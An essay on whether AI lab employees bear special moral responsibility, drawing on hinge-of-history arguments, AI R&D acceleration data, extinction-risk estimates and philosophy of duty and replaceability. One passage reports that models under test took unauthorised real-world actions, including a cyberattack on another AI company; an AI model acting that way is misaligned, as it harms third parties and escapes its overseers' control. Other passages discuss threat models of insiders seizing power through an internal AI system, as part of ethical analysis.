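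The last step is that people alive now can affect the outcome, "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions." Karnofsky called this a big "if". Many possible actions could make matters better or worse, and it is hard to tell which, so he asked readers to be vigilant and not rush to act. In MacAskill's terms, the earlier steps could make the century pivotal, but people are influential only if this last step also holds.

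Karnofsky's argument is also closely connected to the labs. He named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had most shaped his thinking, and he thanked Daniela Amodei, who is Karnofsky's wife and Dario's sister, for detailed comments on drafts. Dario and Daniela are both co-founders of Anthropic. When Karnofsky and Anthropic's leaders agree about how important AI is, their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between people who formed their views independently.

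### What changed MacAskill's mind

By 2025 MacAskill had mostly come around to the view that these years are the hinge. He was working almost entirely on preparing for human-level AI, and he told 80,000 Hours he took seriously the idea that it could arrive within three to five years. Wiblin asked what had happened to his doubts about the hinge of history.

MacAskill said he had been informally comparing how well two ways of reasoning predict events. Some people argue that living at a crucial moment would be very unlikely, that progress has been steady for a century, and that the broad trends will probably continue. Others look at the underlying mechanisms. In early 2020, for example, someone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, even though most broad trends suggested otherwise. MacAskill thought the people who reasoned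 from mechanisms had been right about the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and the progress of AI.

This is good evidence that those people understand technological trends, although MacAskill regretted not keeping a formal score. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, don't share many of his views. It is weaker evidence about whether these years are the hinge, because predicting the price of solar panels correctly doesn't show that someone can judge which events will matter to the long-run future. In 2022 he had complained that nobody has a good record of making such judgments.

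He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and researchers had documented how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing. He added that investment in AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five or ten years should bring unusually large progress. This fills the gap he had found in the argument from economic growth by giving a reason to single out this decade over later ones. He didn't offer a new probability for his original hinge claim.

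*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this pace, MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. People and governments would have had to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think.

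The argument is mostly about growth rates. Human research effort grows by 4% or 5% a year. MacAskill estimates that improvements in algorithms alone let the same chips do about ten times as much AI work each year as the year before. Forethought, the research centre where he works, estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. Once AI can do most of what researchers do, total research effort will grow at something like AI's rate.

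Suppose AI already supplied as much research effort as all human researchers do today. To fit a century of human effort, growing at 5% a year, into ten years, AI's effort would have to slightly more than double each year. That is far below twentyfold, which leaves a lot of room for error. This rough calculation ignores that research gets less efficient when more people work in parallel, and that some experiments take years however many researchers there are. Still, the margin is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* can claim that a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on AI improving itself, and would be likely even if the growth in computing power soon stopped.

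MacAskill thinks self-improvement would speed up progress further. Better AI could write better algorithms, design better chips and eventually run the factories that make them. His colleague Tom Davidson gives only even odds that the cycle of AI improving its own software would sustain itself. If doubling the research effort yields less than twice the improvement, progress jumps forward and then peters out. MacAskill is more confident about automated factories, because two of them can make twice as much as one, and each generation can help design a better successor.

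### How much AI research is AI doing?

All this depends on AI being able to replace researchers, and in 2026 the companies began to publish figures on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

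Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with most of the other work too, so the real gain could be much larger, but the index doesn't measure it. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but a research team can write far more code without learning anything faster.

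METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measured speed more directly. Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress had sped up a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the gain, and found nothing that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

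Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. A doubling of speed, which would fit a century of progress into fifty years, is also much less than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

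OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Before a company trains a model to be a useful assistant, it pretrains the model to predict an enormous amount of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In OpenAI's plot of these losses, the decline accelerates steeply in 2026.

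The acceleration stands out partly because the loss had hardly changed for years before it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because OpenAI had taught its models to reason step by step, an improvement that loss doesn't measure. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might result from the way OpenAI had measured it. OpenAI attributed most of the faster fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

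AI research is speeding up, and AI is now one of the causes, but not the only one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

### The case for slower change

Figures like these come mostly from inside AI companies and from tests that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Many forecasts of a coming explosion extend a METR chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Naam found in new data on AI use at OpenAI and Google that AI managed much shorter tasks when the work was messy. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October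 2026 than the forecasts had predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. He still thinks AI's abilities are impressive.

METR (2026) has also found that AI's help with research is hard to measure. It wrote in July 2026 that existing tests often use textbook problems, which differ from improving a frontier model that experts have already refined. Researchers have estimated their own productivity gains at around two and four times, but the reports that published these figures include warnings to treat them with caution.

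METR therefore tested AI models on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, tried to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. A person would need roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1%, so AI was cheaper only for small improvements. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that METR could distinguish from noise. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results are better evidence of how hard the work is than of what AI can do now.

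*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case by comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps, and the last step depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more intelligent system automatically gains power over people, because people can limit what it can do. If they are right, no small group will settle the future in a few years, because a great many people will shape AI as they adopt it and will have time to correct mistakes.

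MacAskill agrees with some of this. He told 80,000 Hours that people's thinking and institutions won't speed up to match the technology, and that new drugs will still need human trials. He also thought that public opinion might slow AI, just as a worldwide outcry led China to jail the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. But he considers slow institutions a reason for alarm, because they may have to deal with a century of new inventions in ten years.

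I think... 

the disagreement turns on whether AI research has to wait for anyone outside the labs. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use its own model on the day it is ready. Slow adoption is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI will speed up AI research, and a much better reason to doubt that the results will transform the rest of the world within a few years.

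Even if powerful AI comes soon, that doesn't settle how much people can do about it. In January 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor published an essay called *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. If AI arrives early, fewer people will be working on the problem, so each of them may make more of a difference, but they will also have less time to learn what would help.

### High risk is not enough

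The philosopher David Thorstad raised a problem that remains however fast AI improves. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he showed that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make it astronomically valuable to reduce that risk. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

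*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* plus a future worth that same sum again, which together make *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. The benefit is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save. That is a great deal, but far less than the value of a galaxy-wide civilisation, and people in any other century could do as much good by halving their own risk.

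The model assumes that every century is worth the same. If each one is worth *v* more than the last, the benefit becomes *f* × *v*/*r*, which is larger but shrinks as the risk rises. So believing that the world is very dangerous still doesn't strengthen the case that these years are the hinge.

The later fall in risk that the time-of-perils view predicts does help, but it has to come soon. Suppose the risk is one in five per century until the dangerous period ends, and a million safe centuries follow. Halving this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries to humanity's expected future if the danger then ends. If the danger lasts another twenty centuries, humanity has only a little over a 1% chance of surviving them, and the same reduction adds about 1,150 centuries.

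We can't tell from evidence of rapid AI progress whether the risk will fall afterwards. A superintelligence that people controlled might protect them from pandemics, wars and other AIs, which could make the risk very low. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that rapid progress will bring new weapons of mass destruction, which could keep the risk high.

The lock-in view also depends on the risk falling. Values can't outlast the civilisation that holds them, so if the risk stayed high, even a perfect lock-in would probably not shape the future for long.

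## Why would people at AI labs be more responsible than others?

Even if AI makes the coming decade pivotal, it doesn't follow that any particular person has a duty. The argument also needs step 3, that people at frontier labs have unusual influence over how AI turns out, and step 4, that influence or participation creates duties. Step 3 fits MacAskill's point that people alive at the same time can differ greatly in influence. The head of a frontier lab clearly has far more influence over AI than a farmer does, but it is less clear that the lab's accountants and cooks do.

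### Who can change what

A lab's leaders decide which models to train, how much computing power to give to safety research, when to release a model and who may test it first. Competition limits these choices but doesn't remove them. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

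Researchers rarely decide whether to release a model, but they invent the methods that make models more capable or safer, and they are usually the first to notice when something goes wrong. Policy staff influence what lawmakers hear about the technology. Someone who runs the payroll has very little influence over a model, but a security engineer can help stop it from being stolen by someone who could strip out its safeguards.

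Unlike a company, a government can bind every company at once, but it depends on the companies for information. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, with security bodies outside the United States. One of these is Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A British minister may therefore know less about a new model than a junior engineer at the lab that built it.

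Large investors can attach conditions to their money, though someone whose pension fund holds a few shares can't. Members of the public can vote, protest and stop buying the product, and together they may have more power than anyone else, but each of them has almost none.

Experts consider AI developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most risks. Users and other affected people mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts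 thought them the most vulnerable. The companies that supply computing power got comparatively low ratings, which is surprising because nobody can train a frontier model without it.

These ratings can't justify the move from step 3 to step 4. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so an actor could score highly partly because it is powerful. They also asked about kinds of organisation, and a company can be highly responsible without every employee being highly responsible.

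### Staff as a check on power

Lab employees may also have influence that doesn't depend on technical skill. In its document on how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate: soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work.

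*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the argument to states. A government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Automated forces would have no loyalty to the population. AI surveillance could also let a government predict unrest and stop it before protesters put pressure on the institutions they want to change.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a coup could begin inside an AI company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and, without proper oversight, start using it to gain power for themselves. Such a coup might need only a handful of conspirators, far fewer than a traditional one.

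For now, that executive would depend on engineers to run the system, on security staff to grant access and on managers not to ask questions. Even an employee with no say in how the model works might notice a strange access permission. But employees will have less influence as AI takes over their work. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and an employee the company no longer needs can't stop much by refusing to cooperate. So staff who want rules about who may use the most powerful internal systems have a reason to get them soon.

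Anthropic's remedy is to ask Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. This might work if the training works, but Anthropic controls the training, and leaders who wanted an obedient model could try to train one. So people would still have to notice and object. Human refusal has often failed as a check too, because many dictators have found enough willing soldiers, but that is a poor reason to give it up before something reliable has replaced it.

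### The duty to rescue

Influence creates a duty only if some moral principle connects the two. The philosopher Peter Singer proposed a well-known principle that would do so in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972): if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. It makes no difference that they didn't push the child in, or that other people nearby are doing nothing.

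The same principle applies to a researcher who can make an AI catastrophe less likely. About eight billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than someone could save in almost any other job. That figure doesn't include future generations.

Singer's principle, however, applies to everyone who can help. Under it, a senator, a wealthy donor or a mathematician who could retrain would have a duty, while a lab's accountant would have hardly any. Lab researchers would have a special duty on this ground only because they happen to be better placed to help. A defender of the hinge argument could accept this, since step 3 claims only that these people are unusually well placed. But then the duty comes from their position and skills, and leaving the lab wouldn't end it.

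The bystander also knows that pulling the child out will help, whereas people who work on AI often don't know whether their efforts will. A technique that makes a model more reliable may prevent an accident, but it may also help the company sell the model and pay for a more dangerous one. Karnofsky had this problem in mind when he warned readers not to rush to act. For many lab workers, the duty to rescue may therefore start with finding out what would help.

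### Adding to the danger

Most people would expect more from someone who had pushed the child into the pond than from a passer-by. That person should take a greater risk to attempt the rescue and would owe the child something afterwards. If more capable models are more dangerous, the people who make them more capable are adding to the danger, which gives them a reason to reduce it that a passer-by doesn't have.

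This ground fits lab workers better than the duty to rescue does, because it depends on what they have done. It also applies to some of them more than others. A researcher who finds a better way to train models contributes more directly than one who tests models for dangerous abilities, although the tests may help the company bring its product to market.

The difficulty is that so many people contribute. University researchers published many of the methods, chip companies make the hardware, customers pay for the next model, and millions of people wrote the text from which models learn. If any contribution were enough to create a special duty, nearly everybody would have one. But contributions differ in size, and also in purpose. Someone who wrote a blog about gardening in 2009 had no idea that they were helping to build AI. A lab researcher goes to work in order to produce a more capable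 model, and the lab pays them for it. (Whether it matters that a colleague would have done the same work is a separate question.)

### Risk without consent

Nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe that Hubinger, Amodei and others fear, so a critic has to explain what AI developers have done wrong so far. One answer is that they are imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If a stranger points a revolver loaded with one bullet at your head and pulls the trigger, he has wronged you even if the chamber is empty. Hardly any of the eight billion people whom AI might kill have agreed to let a few companies take that risk.

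The usual reply is that we accept risks from other technologies without everyone's consent. Pedestrians don't agree to strangers driving past them at 50 km an hour, and airlines fly over the houses of people who never travel. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is also the most vulnerable to plane crashes, drug side effects and nuclear meltdowns, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them. Requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost all activity. It might also forbid delaying AI out of caution, because patients whose diseases AI could cure haven't consented to the delay.

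This reply shows that the consent of every individual can't be necessary. But roads are acceptable for reasons that don't yet apply to frontier AI. Pedestrians also benefit from roads, an elected government sets the speed limit, and a driver who injures someone has to pay compensation. In other dangerous industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability provide much of this protection, and Saeri and colleagues found that comparable arrangements for AI were new or missing. Liability could never cover extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

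The size of the risk also matters. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7% or 8% of those alive today will die within a decade anyway. A 10% chance of extinction over the same decade would more than double the average person's chance of dying, a risk that no regulator would let an airline impose on the people under its flight paths.

Smaller disasters are more likely. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 12% chance if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. They counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. But Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of such a catastrophe as intolerable.

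If AI caused human extinction, its developers would die along with everyone else. This is some evidence that they are sincere when they say the risk is worth taking, but a drunk driver also risks his own life, and that doesn't give him the right to risk other people's.

The comparison with accepted technology therefore gives good support for building AI under public rules, but little for letting each company choose how much risk the public should bear. A lab worker can't consent to that risk for the public, but they can support laws and outside testing that would give the public some say. They act worse if they help their employer avoid those measures.

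### Knowing the danger and continuing

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, two senior researchers there responded by publicly describing the danger of AI, and both stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal estimate and that he later described the risk from today's models as low.

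Also writing in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said the most senior employees are generally the most worried. He wrote that researchers can nudge AI towards better behaviour but can't make it robustly safe, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align current models.

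Their figures aren't far outside the range of other estimates. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked about losing control of it. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI at around 3% this century, much lower than Hubinger's estimate for a single decade.

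Some critics think the warnings are advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the accusation that the companies want to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. The journalists had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and thought their fear was real. A company might well profit from saying its product is powerful, but it is harder to see how it profits when a senior employee says nobody there knows how to make the next product safe.

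In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation that prompted them. Saying that your industry may kill everyone and then going back to work does sound terrible, but whether it is wrong depends on how your work changes the risk. A firefighter also goes to work believing that the building may burn down.

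Changing the chance of extinction by one in a million amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation, saved if a safety researcher lowers the chance and lost if a colleague raises it by making models more capable. So believing the danger is real makes safety research easier to justify and work on capabilities much harder. Marks says he stays because he hopes his work will reduce the chance of catastrophe. People who train more powerful models, and executives who decide how fast to go, need a different justification.

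Marks said that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Commercial incentives explain their behaviour but don't excuse it. The belief about rivals might justify carrying on, if it is true and if staying in the race makes the outcome safer.

Knowledge of the risk is a problematic basis for giving lab employees a special duty, partly because they are no longer the only people who have it. Anyone who has read Hubinger's post knows what he believes. Basing the duty on knowledge could also punish honesty. If admitting the risk makes employees more blameworthy, careful ones will keep quiet and careless ones will avoid learning about it.

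The second worry rests on a confusion between believing something and saying it. An executive who privately puts the risk at 10% and tells the public not to worry knows what Hubinger knows and has also misled people. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, candour should count in favour of Hubinger and Marks, even for someone who thinks they should leave.

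Lab employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and which safety tests those models failed. That knowledge can give them a duty to tell someone who could act on it, whether or not they also have a duty to resign.

### Does doubt excuse?

Many people who work on AI don't believe it could kill everyone. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but he talks himself out of his doubts because it has survived many voyages and repairs would be expensive. He watches it leave with a clear conscience, and it sinks. Clifford thought the man was guilty despite his sincerity, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. Clifford also thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had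 arrived safely.

On this view, blame depends on how someone came to doubt the danger. An engineer may have studied the arguments and decided, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will change the world slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. If that engineer is wrong, the mistake is an honest one. An engineer who avoided the question because the work is exciting and the pay is good is much more like the shipowner. Lab workers also have less excuse than most people for not looking into the danger, since they can ask colleagues such as Hubinger and Marks.

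*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the duties of states to regulate AI, argues that unpredictability shouldn't reduce AI designers' responsibility, because they know they can't predict what their systems will do. The paper also argues that their responsibility should increase if they go ahead despite a grave risk. This is a good answer to a developer who says that nobody could have known. It works less well against someone who has good evidence that the risk is tiny, because nobody who makes anything new can predict all its effects.

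Someone who doubts Hubinger's estimate would have to be nearly certain that he is wrong before treating AI like an ordinary product. Even if they think he is ten times too pessimistic, they still accept a 1% chance of extinction, which is 80 million deaths in expectation.

If an enormous harm counts even at a tiny probability, anybody could stop anything by claiming that it might cause one. A physicist would have to abandon an experiment because a stranger wrote to say that it would destroy the Earth. Lab workers therefore have to judge whether the people warning them know what they are talking about. Here the warnings come from people who build and test the systems, so ignoring them without investigation is negligent, even though they may be wrong.

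Most people don't examine the case against their own job very carefully. For a junior programmer, this is an ordinary human weakness, but a chief executive deserves more blame for it because he or she has the money and staff to find out and makes decisions that affect far more people.

### Gaining from the risk

People at frontier labs may also owe more because they stand to gain so much. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. At a $2 trillion valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million.

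*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), which argues for sharing the benefits of AI more widely, draws on the idea that those who benefit from a harmful practice may have a special reason to help put it right. But many people outside the labs also benefit from AI. More than a billion people use it, and many others will own shares in AI companies through their pensions. Nor is it wrong to earn money from AI research unless the work itself is wrong, just as a doctor does nothing wrong by earning money during an epidemic. Benefiting from AI is therefore not enough to make lab employees more responsible than others, unless it is combined with the other grounds.

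Benefit is more useful for deciding who should bear the costs. If safety requires a delay that makes AI companies less valuable, it seems fair that the people who would have taken the profits should lose the most. Benefit also affects what we can reasonably ask of an individual. A researcher with $20 million can afford to lose their job for objecting, while a new employee whose visa depends on that job may not be able to take the risk.

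Money also makes it harder to judge the other grounds fairly. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), he said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, so they can't settle the ethical limits of AI alone. He asked for informed critics who would tell the labs when they were failing. His admission is a reason to be cautious whenever someone at a lab, including Anthropic, concludes that their own work is justified.

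### Sharing the responsibility

Nearly all these grounds apply to other people as well as to lab workers. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility that starts from this fact. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) uses clothing made in sweatshops as its main example. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is to blame in the ordinary way. But the owner also faces pressure from brands that want low prices, the brands compete for shoppers, and governments compete for factories. Most of these people follow the accepted rules, but together they keep the workers in terrible conditions, which Young called structural injustice.

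Young thought that looking for a culprit, which she called the liability model, wasn't enough in such cases. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, doesn't imply blame, and requires people to work with others. She proposed that what each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

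Most of these apply strongly to lab workers. Executives and leading researchers have a lot of power, though a cook at a lab has very little. Most technical staff are privileged enough to take some risk with their careers. Everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction. Lab workers also have unusual collective ability, because they share workplaces and their employers need them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A similar number of strangers with the same opinions would have attracted much less attention.

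Young thought that victims share the responsibility too, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the problem best. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing that people affected by AI lack the power to reduce the risk, so giving them responsibility lets the powerful avoid it. Both can be partly right, because it is reasonable to ask citizens to vote and protest as long as nobody blames them when a company they can't control causes a disaster.

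The same worry applies to the model as a whole. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model plays down the guilt of American voters, who continued the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. The chief executive of an AI company might welcome the model, since they could agree that responsibility is widely shared and carry on as before. Young designed the model for problems with thousands of minor contributors, whereas a few identifiable companies build frontier AI, and some of their leaders have written at length about the danger.

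The philosopher Maeve McKeown revised Young's theory to deal with powerful people. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains her revision in a discussion of how researchers test AI. McKeown calls an injustice *avoidable* when powerful agents could change the conditions behind it but fail to, and *deliberate* when they maintain those conditions for their own gain. In both cases, she holds that they have a moral responsibility to change them. On this version, a lab's leaders have much more responsibility than its programmers, and they can't escape it by pointing out that everybody contributed.

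A leader might answer that no single company can avoid the danger. According to Saeri and colleagues, a developer that slows down for safety is the only one to lose business, while everyone shares the benefit. If that is true, it excuses a leader for failing to solve the problem alone, but not for lobbying against rules that would make every company slow down together.

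## Does it matter that someone else would do the job?

An engineer at a frontier lab can make much the same excuse as a chief executive who says that no single company could avoid the danger. The engineer can say that if they turned the job down, the lab would hire somebody else and build the same model at about the same time. If that is true, the engineer is replaceable. Philosophers have argued about replaceability since the 1970s, mostly in connection with weapons research.

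Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined a young chemist called George who can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. Worry about that zeal is partly why he wants George to take the job.

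A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being, would say that George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong, because he held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He called it an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, because his actions would then no longer come from anything he believes in.

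Williams didn't think that people should always refuse to do something terrible, whatever the consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. He mentioned that Jim's case may differ from George's because the captives are real people standing in front of Jim. A lab worker is more like George in this respect, because nobody can identify the people whom one engineer's refusal would save.

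### What refusing can change

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, pointed out that if "someone else would do the job" is a good defence, it also defends hired killers and concentration camp guards, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. But Glover also thought that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would find this excuse hard to answer.

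Glover didn't think the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", helped. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but that doesn't describe George's choice, which is whether to accept a post that an equally able chemist would otherwise fill. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the world would have the same weapons as before.

Glover found the side effects of taking the job a more promising place to look for an answer. A chemist who turns it down can look for more useful research, while the rival who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Accepting the job also makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who know the chemist, and refusing it on principle makes such work slightly less respectable. A rival who failed to get the job would not affect their view of weapons work, because he would only complain about the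 shortage of jobs.

Some of these effects build on themselves, which Glover called spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, so others lose confidence too. If a few respected researchers refused to work at frontier labs, others might find it easier to refuse, and the labs would lose more than the first few people. Nobody can say in advance whether such a spiral would start or how many refusals it would take. Glover also admitted that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects may have a good consequentialist case for taking the job.

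George's case is also unusual because he would do the harmful work more slowly than his rival. A lab normally hires the candidate it expects to get the most done. An engineer could plan to work slowly, but would still have to do well enough to keep the job. Glover also warned that someone who lives a lie at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

### Where the other candidate goes

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) used the idea to compare careers. His example is Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't applied, the charity would have hired someone who saved nine, so her real contribution is one life a week.

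Subtracting what would have happened anyway can also make a harm smaller. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company instead. The company adds to climate change, but it would have done so with any other engineer in her place. If she gives most of a high salary to good charities, her decision helps many people and leaves nobody worse off. MacAskill concluded that it is often better to take a morally controversial job and donate the money than to take a harmless job that pays less.

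People who use the excuse tend to forget that he limited this conclusion. He asked only which career does the most good and left open what anyone is obliged to do. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. And most of the good in his example comes from Sophie's donations, so the argument only partly applies to an engineer who keeps the salary.

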